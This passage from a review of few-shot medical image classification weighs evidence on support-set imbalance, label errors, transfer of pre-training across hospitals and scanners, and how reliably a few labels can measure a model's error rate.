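| LP++ | 58.0% | 56.1% | 53.9% |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

The fine-tuned TIP-Adapter is the best method on balanced sets, but on realistic ones it is no better than zero-shot classification, which uses no examples. On retinal photographs it fell to 46.8%, ten points below zero-shot. Most of this loss comes from imbalance rather than missing classes, since it had already dropped to 52.0% when every class had at least one example. Imbalance probably hurts because TIP-Adapter adds up a new image's similarity to each stored example, so a class with ten examples gets ten times as many contributions as a class with one.

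SS-Text+, the method that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose, lost only 2.8 points. It builds the prototype of each class from the class name and the labelled images together. If $t_c$ is the embedding of the name, $\bar{x}_c$ the average of the $K_c$ labelled images of class $c$, and $N$ the total number of labels, their formula comes to

$$w_c = t_c + \frac{K_c^2}{N}\,\bar{x}_c.$$

With 20 labels in total, if a class has ten images, their average has five times the weight of the class name in the prototype. If it has one image, that image has a twentieth of the weight of the name. If it has none, the prototype is the name alone, so the model can still predict a disease for which it has no examples. A further step pushes the prototypes apart, which adds 0.7 points when classes have sixteen examples on average.

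Like any method that relies on class names, this one is likely to be weakest for very rare diseases. The inventors of SS-Text+ also ran the comparison themselves, and they used fixed settings for the rival methods because tuning them would take more labels. Some of the rivals might do better with tuning.

Kang and colleagues got less encouraging results when they ran SS-Text+ on BiomedCLIP. With balanced sets of one example per class, SS-Text+ averaged 49.3%, against 54.4% for zero-shot. On a measure that weights all classes equally, the two were about level. With sixteen examples, SS-Text+ was well ahead on both measures.

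Published few-shot results on balanced medical data are therefore probably too optimistic for a clinic that labels patients as they arrive. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues mention that Quilt's developers got better results with their tissue model from a few balanced examples than from the whole unbalanced dataset. A hospital should search its archive for severe cases if it can, even if that means leaving some mild ones unlabelled.

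### Wrong and disputed labels

A wrong label can do more damage than an unlucky choice. In the worked example, suppose someone mislabels a class B case scoring 9 as A and uses it in place of the A example scoring 2. The A examples now score 9, 3 and 4, so A's average rises from 3 to 5.33. The case scoring 6 is now 0.67 from A's average and 2 from B's, so it switches to A. The probability formula from the first section, which gave B 99.3%, now gives A 97%, so the output shows no sign of the mistake. With sixteen examples per class, the same swap would move A's average by only 0.44, and the case would stay with B.

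Even careful labelling can leave errors in a support set. If 5% of labels are wrong, a support set of 25 examples has a 72% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

Tran and Shen (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Distillation for Prompt Tuning Biomedical Vision-Language Models*, tested their method on ten medical datasets with sixteen examples per class, after changing some of the labels at random to another class. The method averaged 76.0% with 2 of the sixteen labels changed, 71.0% with 8, 64.6% with 12 and 60.6% with all 16. An older method, BiomedCoOp, scored one to three points lower each time.

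A model could average 60.6% accuracy even when every label it learned from was wrong. Both methods keep the adapted model close to written descriptions of the classes, so much of the information it uses doesn't come from the labels. Kang and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 55.9% on the same datasets, with different test images. This result is some of the best evidence for the pre-training view, because the class names alone account for much of the accuracy. But some losses were large, such as on brain scans, where accuracy fell from 81.8% with two wrong labels per class to 51.4% with sixteen.

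The experiment's conditions are also easier than those in real use in two ways. With sixteen examples, most labels are still correct when a few are wrong, but a 1-shot class with a wrong label has no correct example. The experiment's errors are also random, so they partly cancel out. A doctor who tends to read early disease as normal repeats the same error, and averaging more of that doctor's labels doesn't remove it.

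Some labels are disputed rather than wrong, because specialists disagree about where one grade ends and the next begins. The adapted model then learns the opinion of whoever labelled the support set. If the same person also labels the test cases, the measured accuracy won't reveal the problem. Few-shot learning has an advantage because three specialists can review 25 images in an afternoon and replace any they disagree about, which they couldn't do for a training set of 25,000.

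### Better examples and unlabelled images

In *Context Matters*, Gehad, Zerefa and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing better examples helps a model that outlines a structure in a medical image after seeing a few outlined examples. For each new image, they compared 40 random sets of examples with a set of the most similar images. With a single example, choosing by similarity raised the median overlap score by 0.16 on heart ultrasound and by 0.14 on white blood cells. With sixteen examples, the gap mostly closed, because a random set of that size usually contains a similar image.

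As in the wound study by Martvel and colleagues, the software chose examples from a large labelled pool, here 80% of each dataset. A team with only five labelled images would have no such pool. It could still use similarity before labelling, by picking typical and varied images for the specialist to label, but this experiment didn't test that. Gehad and colleagues also split the data by image, not by patient, so the most similar example of a heart may sometimes have been another frame from the same patient.

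Gehad and colleagues also tested whether a second model could warn of poor outlines, as the safeguards view requires. They trained it to predict from the new image and the example images whether the outline would be poor. For the thigh bone in hip X-rays, it scored 0.92 with 32 examples and 0.60 with one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The warning was therefore least reliable when the choice of examples mattered most. Training the second model also took many labelled images.

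Unlabelled images are easier to obtain than labelled ones. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) extends SS-Text+ to use an average of 24 unlabelled images per class. The method first sorts these images into classes using prototypes made from the class names. It keeps each class's share of the unlabelled images close to its share of the support set, and gives a class with no labelled examples a small default share. It then recomputes the prototypes from the class names, the labelled images and the sorted images, and repeats the process three times.

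On twelve medical datasets with realistic support sets, averaged over 50 draws, this approach beat SS-Text+ by 10.9 points with an average of one label per class, 7.1 with two, 2.7 with four, 1.3 with eight and 0.3 with sixteen. With the unlabelled images, one label per class worked about as well as four without them. This is the most practical of the remedies because hospitals have plenty of unlabelled scans.

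The method helps least with the rarest diseases. With five classes, it uses 120 unlabelled images. If a disease appears in one scan in a thousand, there is an 11% chance that any of the 120 shows it, but the method will still assign some of the images to that disease. On mBRSET, a set of retinal photographs, all the methods did only moderately well. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu attribute such failures to embeddings in which the classes overlap. The overlap corresponds to the 1 in the factor $1 + 1/k$, and neither more examples nor better ones will remove it.

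### What would settle the question

The studies that tested several sets of examples drew each set at random from one collection. In practice, a specialist chooses and labels images from one hospital's patients, who share a scanner and often a neighbourhood. These examples could be better than random ones, because a specialist avoids odd images, or worse, because the images are all alike.

In a decisive experiment, specialists at many hospitals would each assemble a support set of five examples per class for the same task, with the usual imbalance and labelling mistakes. Researchers would adapt one pre-trained model separately to each set and test all the versions on the same few thousand cases. A 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of support sets requires 59 sets, and measuring how bad the worst 5% are requires a few hundred. The experiment would have to use a common disease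 as a stand-in for a rare one, because only a common disease supplies enough cases.

The pre-training view would be right about this question if the worst 5% of versions scored within two or three points of the average, both overall and on the rarest class, and the gap shrank with each new generation of pre-trained models. A hospital could then treat another hospital's results with the same model as good evidence about its own version, if their patients and scanners were similar. If the gap stayed at ten points or more, each hospital would have to test its own version. Researchers could test the safeguards view on the same versions by checking whether the bad ones refer more cases to a person.

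## Whether pre-training carries over to the new setting

In the pre-training view, a few labels are enough because the model learned the rest beforehand. That works only if what it learned applies to the new images. Standard benchmarks rarely test this, because they usually take the pre-training images and the test images from the same collection.

### How much benchmarks gain from familiar images

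A typical benchmark splits one image collection by class. A model might pre-train on robins and ferrets and then be tested on finches and meerkats. The test classes are new, but the model has already trained on thousands of photographs of the same size and style. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call this in-domain pre-training. They compared it with out-of-domain pre-training, which uses a different dataset, and with no pre-training.

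The study used eight datasets: five of handwriting, hieroglyphs or musical notation, two of everyday photographs, and one of organs in medical scans. Each dataset served as the target in turn, with the others as outside sources. All three architectures, including prototypical networks, classify a new case by comparing it with the support examples.

In-domain pre-training raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over no pre-training, and out-of-domain pre-training raised it by 23.75. The standard protocol, which pre-trains in-domain, therefore overstates accuracy by an average of 9.66 points for anyone who has to pre-train on data from another domain. A team working on a rare disease is usually in that position because it lacks a large labelled collection of similar images.

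The choice of outside source also matters a lot. On Omniglot, a set of characters from fifty alphabets, in-domain pre-training gave 61.7% with twenty classes and five examples of each. The seven outside sources gave between 45.5% and 72.6%, so the best one beat in-domain pre-training. Across all targets, the best source beat the worst by 11.2 points on average, even after fine-tuning on the support sets.

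The results of that fine-tuning step are evidence against the pre-training view. Fine-tuning added 7.69 points after out-of-domain pre-training and only 1.37 after in-domain pre-training, which would close about two thirds of the 9.66-point gap. If the examples only identified the task, fine-tuning on them should add little in either case. The model evidently also learns about an unfamiliar kind of image from them. On the medical scans, fine-tuning on ten examples per class added 16.97 points. Fine-tuning helps least when labels are scarcest, with an average gain over all datasets of only 3.80 points from one example per class.

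The exact figures probably don't apply to current medical models. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues resized every image to 40 × 40 pixels and trained small networks from scratch. Their only medical dataset has eleven classes of organ, and recognising an organ is much easier than recognising a disease in it.

### Why similarity is no guarantee

To explain the gap, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues borrow a formula from the theory of learning across domains. In simplified notation,

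$$R_{\text{new}} \lesssim R_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda.$$

Here $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on tasks from the new domain, and $R_{\text{source}}$ is the error on tasks like those in pre-training. The distance $d$ measures how much the distributions of the network's embeddings differ between the two kinds of image. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error that would remain even with the best single classifier for both domains using those embeddings. If the source error is 5%, $d$ is 20 points and $\lambda$ is 5 points, the error on the new domain could be as high as about 20% according to the formula.

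A developer can measure the source error before release, and a hospital can estimate $d$ from unlabelled images, but measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the new setting. In the second section's example of collapsed lungs with chest drains, a small $d$ could therefore be misleading. If the network's embeddings record little besides the drain, X-rays from two hospitals might have similar embeddings, even though no classifier using those embeddings could find the disease in untreated patients.

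The formula is not a guarantee even when all three terms are known. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues write $\lesssim$ rather than $\le$ because the classical results were not formulated for few-shot tasks with new classes. The formula also describes an average over many tasks rather than the single task a hospital has.

They also tested whether a team could pick a good source without pre-training on every candidate. They combined measures such as brightness, number of classes and overlap between embeddings into one score. The source with the highest score came within a median of 1.37 points of the best one. However, they had chosen this score because it correlated with the accuracy gains on the same eight datasets, and they describe no test on a dataset left out of that choice. Simply preferring a source of the same broad type, such as handwriting for handwriting, may do nearly as well, since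 it came within a median of 2.41 points.

Source datasets need not be labelled, which makes it easier to find one similar to the target. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treated each unlabelled image as its own class and trained the network to match it with altered copies. This gained 27.71 points, compared with 27.97 with real labels. A hospital's archive of unlabelled scans might therefore be a good source, though the researchers tested the method only on images from outside the target domain.

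### Realistic images in pre-training

Two datasets of the same kind of object can prepare a model very differently. In *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026) trained a detector to find and name pills, a task where a mistake could lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. They trained one version on 8,973 images of single pills on plain backgrounds, covering 196 types. They trained the other on 8,262 images covering only 32 types, but with several pills in each scene, often in a pill organiser and partly hidden.

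Chu and colleagues then adapted both versions to five new types of pill and tested them on 133 images of overlapping pills. The table shows how often the detector named a pill correctly when it considered the right region and what share of pills it missed.

| Examples per type | Correct, single-pill training | Correct, realistic training | Missed, single-pill training | Missed, realistic training |
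|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1% | 40.6% | 81.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 37.2% | 62.5% | 46.5% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 74.0% | 34.2% | 21.0% |

With realistic training, the detector named pills correctly slightly more often after one example per type than it did after five examples without such training, but it also missed slightly more pills. Six times as many pill types in the base data didn't make up for the lack of clutter. Even the best version missed a fifth of the pills, so it isn't reliable enough to check a patient's medicines on its own.

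Some of the difference may come from the labels rather than the scenes. In the single-pill dataset, the box around each pill is the whole image, so the detector never learned to separate neighbouring pills. Chu and colleagues also report accuracies of 98.9% and 99.4% with one example, but these are averages over the last 500 rounds of fine-tuning and probably reflect mainly how well the detector had learned its support examples. They therefore probably exaggerate the fall to 13.1% and 40.6%.

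### Medical against general pre-training

It was already doubtful in 2024 that medical pre-training, though closer to the task, beats general pre-training. *Navigating Data Scarcity using Foundation Models* (2024) compared sixteen models on nineteen medical image datasets. It found that the medical model BiomedCLIP did best on average with very few examples, but very large general models did best with slightly more.

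*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compares ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models with the general models they were built from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did significantly better on questions about clinical notes in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. Neither medical vision-language model was consistently better than its general model. Jeong and colleagues made the comparison fair by giving each model its own best prompt and examples, but they chose these using up to 500 further labelled questions per dataset, which a real few-shot user wouldn't have.

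Newer medical models do somewhat better. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 410 biomedical datasets and finds that about half of the medically adapted models beat their general counterparts. The most successful, MedGemma-4B, did better than its counterpart on 18.7% of questions, worse on 13.4% and the same on the rest. The Lingshu medical models improved on three older benchmarks but got worse on the matching parts of the new test. This may be because their medical training included training images from the older benchmarks, which would be a modern form of the in-domain bias.

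General models have also improved quickly. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), medical training raised two text models' scores by about 17% and 20% in relative terms, but a general model with no medical tuning had the highest average. *MedProb* (2026) examined the embeddings of vision-language models and found that medical training didn't consistently make the right answer easier to extract with a simple classifier of the kind many few-shot methods depend on.

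Whether pre-training on images carries over depends on what the images show. In *ProtoCAM* (2026), a network pre-trained on everyday photographs beat one pre-trained on radiology images at classifying breast ultrasound from five examples per class. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that DINOv3, a general image model, matched the best medical model on three-dimensional scans once properly adapted. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) found in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* that general pre-training was enough for most retinal tasks, but that a specialised model was justified for grading diabetic eye disease. The last two comparisons used more labels than a few-shot learner gets.

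Tissue slides are the clearest exception. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found DINOv3 competitive on chest X-rays but far behind specialised models on slides, where it did no better than a much older general network. Magnified tissue has few of the outlines and objects that fill ordinary photographs, so it makes sense that less of the pre-training carries over.

### New hospitals

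Defenders of pre-training can reply that the Alicante experiments used tiny networks, and that today's models are trained on so many kinds of image that few settings are new to them. The best direct test of this in medicine is a 2025 brain-scan competition, which Munk, Cerri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*. Teams pre-trained models on large collections of scans, then fine-tuned them on a few labelled cases from India or Boston. The organisers tested all nineteen models on scans of patients in Denmark.

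For each task, the table compares the best model pre-trained only on the 60,529 scans the organisers supplied with two models that had no pre-training. One of these two was trained on the same foreign cases and the other on Danish cases.

| Task | Foreign cases for fine-tuning | No pre-training, foreign cases | No pre-training, Danish cases | Best pre-trained model, foreign cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
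| Detecting a stroke (area under the curve) | 21 | 57.9% | 68.4% | 78.9% |
| Outlining a tumour (overlap, 0 to 1) | 23 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Estimating age from the brain (average error) | 200 | 16.8 years | 13.1 years | 11.0 years |

This is strong evidence that pre-training helps across hospitals. Sixteen of the nineteen models ranked above the one that learned from the same foreign cases without pre-training. In each task, the best pre-trained model also beat the one trained on Danish cases. For strokes, the model trained on Danish cases had 80 labelled cases, compared with 21 for the pre-trained model. For the other two tasks, the numbers were equal or nearly so.

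The competition is much weaker evidence that anyone could rely on the results. An overlap of 0.26 means the outlines were mostly wrong. The table also overstates the benefit of pre-training because it shows the winner of each task, which a hospital couldn't have identified in advance. The best model at detecting strokes scored 0.003 at outlining tumours, and several others detected strokes no better than guessing. Larger models and longer pre-training brought no reliable improvement, so waiting for bigger models may not help. Since all the test patients were Danish, the competition doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost in the move between countries.

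Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, did measure that loss, though with hundreds of training images rather than a handful. They compared DINOv2, a general model pre-trained on everyday photographs, with U-Nets trained from scratch. U-Nets are the standard networks for outlining structures in medical images. On breast ultrasound from the original source, a U-Net reached an overlap of 0.82 and DINOv2 0.80. On images from two other institutions, the U-Net lost 0.17 on average and DINOv2 lost 0.09. Pre-training therefore roughly halved the loss on breast ultrasound, and it cut the loss by about a quarter for polyps in the bowel.

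However, when Kutlusan and Li cut the training set to 130 images, DINOv2 marked nothing in 96 of 576 outside images, all of which contained a polyp. A U-Net trained on the same 130 images did this once. DINOv2 had the better average overlap, but missing a polyp is more dangerous than outlining it roughly, because a doctor can correct a rough outline but may never look for a polyp that the software didn't mark. Most of the missed polyps were small. Kutlusan and Li suggest that DINOv2 missed them because it divides each image into a coarse grid, in which such a polyp fills only two or three squares, but they didn't test this.

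A few local labels can help a model adjust to a new site. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) tested adaptation with one to thirty labelled cases on three outside datasets and found that five to ten gave nearly all of the benefit. This fits the pre-training view well. The method adjusts only the last part of the network, so if the model is still too inaccurate after ten cases, using the same method with another twenty is unlikely to fix it.

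### New scanners

In the worked example from the first section, class A scores centred on 3 and class B scores on 8, with a boundary at 5.5. Suppose a new scanner adds 2 to every score. Class A now centres on 5, but a model adapted on the old scanner keeps its boundary at 5.5. With a standard deviation of 1, it misclassifies 31% of class A cases, up from 0.6%. The area under the curve doesn't reveal these errors, because it depends only on the order of the cases, which hasn't changed. Support examples from the new scanner would move the boundary to 7.5 and bring the class A error rate back to 0.6%.

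Something similar happens with real tissue slides. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers scanned identical slides on different devices. The area under the curve stayed largely stable, but the match between the models' predicted probabilities and the true rates shifted. Neither model size nor the amount of pre-training reliably predicted which models would be robust to a change of scanner. Because of the shift in probabilities, a prediction-set threshold tuned on one scanner could fail on another.

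Local examples don't solve the problem if only some of the classes have them. A hospital might use its own images for class A and borrow images of a rare disease, class B, from a specialist centre whose scanner adds 2 to the measurement. The class averages are then 3 and 10, so the boundary is at 6.5, and the model has partly learned to recognise images from the specialist centre. The hospital's own patients with the disease still average 8, so the model misses 6.7% of them instead of 0.6%.

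Pathology models are prone to this mistake. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that all strongly encode which medical centre an image came from. The models misclassified cancers because the images resembled those of other classes from the same centre. People can see some of these differences too. In the examples in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), the same type of tissue is markedly more purple in images from one Dutch hospital than in those from another.

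Later models do better but still have this problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a test of twenty pathology models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, as the pre-training view predicts. None was fully robust, and correcting both the colours and the embeddings didn't remove the drops in performance between centres. For chest X-rays, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) similarly warn in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* that medical vision-language models can seem reliable on familiar data but fail on data from a different source.

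Developers can train some of this sensitivity away. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a pathology model that was penalised during training for revealing which hospital an image came from. A classifier's score for identifying the hospital from the model's embeddings then fell from 94.8% to 57.9%, where guessing scores 50%. In another case, training against scanner differences also slightly improved the prediction of a cancer mutation. But developers can only train against differences that appear in the training data, and a new hospital may differ in other ways.

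On this evidence, pre-training usually carries over well enough to beat starting from scratch, often by a wide margin. But the pre-training view can justify relying on one hospital's results at another only if performance drops are modest and predictable, and the evidence doesn't show that they are.

### An experiment across hospitals

A better test would use one pre-trained model and about ten hospitals whose images were not in its pre-training data. Each hospital would adapt the model with five labelled examples per class, and researchers would test every adapted version at every hospital. With a thousand test cases at each, they could measure an accuracy near 90% to within about two percentage points. They would need extra cases of the rarest class, because a drop in accuracy on that class would barely change the average.

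Comparing versions at the same hospital would show how much local examples help. The researchers could separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients by scanning the same material on several machines, as the 2026 review also recommends. This is easy with tissue slides but harder with X-rays and CT, because every repeat exposes the patient to more radiation.

The researchers would also have to predict each hospital's loss of accuracy from its unlabelled images before seeing any test labels, using a formula fixed on other hospitals' data. The pre-training view would pass if locally adapted versions stayed within two or three points of their expected accuracy at nearly every hospital, including on the rarest class, or if the researchers correctly predicted which hospitals would be exceptions. If one hospital in ten lost ten points without warning, no hospital could rely on the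 others' results, because it could have the same unexpected loss.

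## Whether a handful of labels can measure the error rate

If hospitals can't rely on each other's results, each has to measure the error rate of its own version of the model, usually after using all its labelled images for adaptation.

Task-level evaluation measures one adapted model on the one task people will use it for. A benchmark averages hundreds of rough measurements, so their errors mostly cancel, but a task-level evaluation has only one measurement, so its error remains.

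### Testing on the support set

A team whose only labelled data is the support set has three standard ways to find test cases. Suppose the set contains 25 images, five from each of five classes.

In hold-out testing, the team sets aside a few of the 25 images, say one from each class, fits the model to the other twenty and counts how many of the five it gets right. Five-fold cross-validation divides the images into five groups, fits the model five times with a different group left out each time, and averages the scores. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits 25 models, each to 24 images, and tests each on the remaining image. In bootstrapping, software draws 25 images at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some come up several times and about nine never do. It fits the model to the drawn images, tests it on the others, and repeats this many times.

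None of these procedures tests the model the hospital will use. That model learns from all 25 images, while the models in the tests learn from 20, 24 or about 16 different ones. With thousands of images the difference would hardly matter, but a few-shot learner gets noticeably worse when it loses an example, so the tests tend to underestimate the final model's accuracy. With only one image per class, holding an image out leaves its class with no examples.

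Leave-one-out testing gives up only one image, but it can underestimate accuracy when the support set is balanced. Holding out an image leaves its class one example short of the others. A classifier that always picks the most common class in its training data would then score 0%, because the right answer is never the most common class. Its real accuracy on five equally common classes is 20%.

Shimabucoro and colleagues measured in 2023 how well these procedures work. They ran five few-shot methods on three image benchmarks, using tasks with five classes and five examples of each. For every task, they estimated the model's accuracy from the support set alone and compared the estimate with the accuracy on a query set several times larger. The table gives the results for prototypical networks (the class-average method) on a benchmark of small everyday photographs, along with the range across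 all fifteen combinations of method and benchmark.

| Procedure | Average estimate (true accuracy 66.1%) | Average error on a single task | Range of average errors, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 63.7% | 16.6 points | 7.3 to 27.4 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 64.0% | 9.0 points | 4.7 to 14.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.7% | 16.1 points | 9.8 to 52.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 37.7% | 26.5 points | 10.6 to 43.5 |

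Hold-out testing and five-fold cross-validation estimate accuracy about equally well on average over many tasks, but on a single task hold-out testing's error is nearly twice as large. Five-fold cross-validation had the smallest error in all fifteen combinations. Leave-one-out cross-validation was worst for MAML, a method that fine-tunes a whole network on the examples. On one benchmark, it gave MAML an accuracy of 16.8%, which is worse than guessing, when the true figure was 69.5%.

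Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude that every combination had at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than 10 points. They base this on plots for one benchmark, and it can't be true of all three benchmarks. The smallest average error was 4.7 points, for a method called R2D2, and errors with that average can exceed 10 points at most 47% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 9 points means about a 37% chance of being wrong by more than 10. That risk is still too high for a hospital that needs to know whether its model is right 75% or 95% of the time.

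Most of this error comes from the number of images, and a better procedure would remove little of it. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a team tests it on 25 completely new cases. The measured accuracy will miss the true one by 7.3 points on average, through luck alone. Five-fold cross-validation, with typical errors of 9 to 14 points, is therefore not much worse than a fresh test of the same size. With five new cases the average miss would be about 16 points, which is close to the result for hold-out testing. (R2D2's 4.7 points is better than a fresh test of 25 cases should manage, and no other combination came below 8.7, so that figure may be a fluke or a mistake.)

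The methods in this experiment are old, and current models are more accurate, which makes the uncertainty in measuring their accuracy smaller in percentage points. But for a model that is right 95% of the time, accuracy measured on 25 cases has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, nearly as large as the 5% error rate the team wants to measure.

Some researchers have tried to predict a classifier's accuracy from how closely it fits its own training examples. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) compared the two for a simple classifier across 10,000 tasks. The relation was roughly linear with five examples per class but much weaker with one, and tasks on which the one-example classifier did badly were very hard to detect.

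### Choosing a model with the same labels

A handful of labels may not be enough even for a team that needs only to know which of several models is best. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that even the best procedure's ranking correlated with the true one at only about 0.4, where 1 means the same order. Ranking could have been easier than measuring accuracy, because an estimate that is 10 points too low for every model still puts them in the right order.

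They also used the estimates to pick one of the five methods separately for each task. On one benchmark, someone who knew the test answers could have reached 80.1% by picking the best method for each task. Choosing by the best estimates gave 73.4%, compared with 72.1% for using R2D2 on every task. On the other two benchmarks, choosing by the estimates did worse than using the single best method throughout, though a team couldn't have known in advance which method that was.

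The same problem affects the settings of a single method, such as how fast it learns. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) shows that accuracy on a 1-shot task with satellite images depends heavily on two such settings, and that cross-validation on the few examples doesn't choose them reliably. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* cites a large benchmark study that also found cross-validation unreliable for this. According to that study, published rankings of methods depend mostly on which methods had extra labels for tuning.

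Using the same few labels to choose a setting and estimate its accuracy also makes the estimate too high. If a team tests ten settings that are all about 70% accurate, using 25 cases for each, and the scores are independent, the best score will overstate accuracy by about 14 points on average. In practice the team would test all the settings on the same cases, so the scores would rise and fall together and the overstatement would be smaller.

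*Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) retrieves outside images of the same classes to use for validation. Choosing settings by accuracy on these images alone fails because they differ from the support images. Adapting the model to the support images steadily lowers its accuracy on the retrieved ones, so the best setting appears to be no adaptation at all. The paper therefore weighs the gain on the support images against the loss on the retrieved ones. This helps to choose settings, but neither score is the error rate on the hospital's patients.

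### How much a run of correct answers shows

Suppose a team does manage to keep $n$ cases out of the adaptation, and the model gets every one right. If its true error rate is $e$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-e)^n$. A 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

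For more than about twenty cases this is close to $3/n$. The same reasoning gives a limit when the model makes one mistake.

| Test cases | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

A model that gets five out of five answers right could therefore still be wrong almost half the time. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) give the general version of this upper limit on the error rate, for any number of errors, and note that no limit based on test results alone can be tighter.

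A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 2%, it has a 70% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 cases. After even one mistake, the team could no longer claim an error rate below 5%. If the team repeated the test until the model made no mistakes, it would have no valid limit on the error rate.

The cases must also be independent and come from the setting where the model will work. Fifty-nine frames from one patient's ultrasound video provide little more evidence than a single case. A low limit on the overall error rate may still allow a high rate of the errors that matter most. If 5% of 299 patients have the disease, the test includes about 15 of them, and a model that finds all 15 could still miss 18% of patients with the disease.

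### Guarantees that need no test set

Learning theory offers another kind of limit on the error rate, using only the training examples. A classifier that fits its training examples well will probably do well on new ones, unless the learner had so many classifiers to choose from that one was bound to fit by luck. The limit therefore depends on how flexible the learner is.

The oldest measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, $V$. This is the largest number of examples that the learner could fit perfectly whatever their labels were. Mohsin and Abdulrashid (2025), in *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging*, apply the standard result to medical images. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error rate the learner can reach, with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

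$$n \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left(V \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labelled examples. A linear classifier on an embedding of 512 numbers has a VC dimension of 513. For a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 118,000 labels if the constant $C$ is 1. Even a single cut-off on a single score, with $V = 1$, needs 530. Mohsin and Abdulrashid suggest using the formula to judge whether a dataset is large enough, but they leave $C$ unspecified and illustrate their theory only on synthetic images, so a hospital couldn't get an actual number from it.

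The formula asks for so many labels because it has to hold for any embedding, including one in which the classes are hopelessly mixed. It gives no credit for pre-training. A newer family of limits, called PAC-Bayes, does give credit. The developer writes down, before seeing the labels, which classifiers are plausible. The limit then depends on a quantity $K$ that measures how far the labels have moved the learner from that starting point. One of the tightest versions that Foong and colleagues describe becomes, when the learner makes no errors on its $n$ training examples,

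$$e \le 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{K + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The zero-failure limit has the same form, with only $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the numerator over $n$. With 25 test cases and 95% confidence, the zero-failure limit is 11%. With 25 training examples, the PAC-Bayes limit is 19% even when $K$ is zero, meaning the learner has learned nothing from the labels, and 34% when $K$ is 5.

The second section argued that a few examples only have to pick out one of a million known tasks. If the million are equally plausible beforehand, picking one gives $K = \ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$. A perfect fit to 25 examples then guarantees only that the error rate is below 53%. The model may well be much better than that, but the support set can't show it, because among a million classifiers that are each wrong 40% of the time, about three would be expected to fit 25 random examples perfectly by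 luck. Bringing the limit down to 5% would take about 400 training examples, compared with 59 test cases.

Foong and colleagues tested how good these limits could be with 30 labels, using simple artificial tasks with one input and two classes. They tuned both the learners and the limits on 80,000 such tasks. The best guarantee still came from setting aside 18 labels as a test set, but the learner trained on the other 12 had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes learner, which used all 30.

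### Borrowing from related tasks

A defender of pre-training would object that these calculations start from ignorance. A hospital that adapts a well-known model knows how it did on other diseases, and that should count for something. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, show how to count it. They combine the accuracy $z$ measured on a few test cases with the accuracy $f$ that results on other tasks would predict:

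$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sigma^2 f + A\,z}{\sigma^2 + A}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $z$ due to the small number of test cases, and $A$ is the variance of true accuracies around their predictions. The prediction gets most of the weight when the test is tiny, and the test result gets most of it when tasks are unpredictable.

Suppose results on other tasks predict an accuracy of 70%, but the model gets 14 of 16 test cases right, or 87.5%. If a model is right about 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 16 cases has a standard deviation of 10 points. If true accuracies also vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction and the test result get equal weight, and the estimate is 79%. The prediction then provides as much information as another 16 test cases.

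In general, knowledge of other tasks gives as much information as $p(1-p)/A$ test cases, where $p$ is the model's accuracy and $A$ is the square of the scatter. At 80% accuracy, that is 64 cases if the scatter is 5 points and about 300 if it is 2.3 points. This knowledge could therefore replace a proper test only if developers can predict a model's accuracy on a new task to within two or three points. The results from new hospitals and scanners in the previous section suggest that they can't yet.

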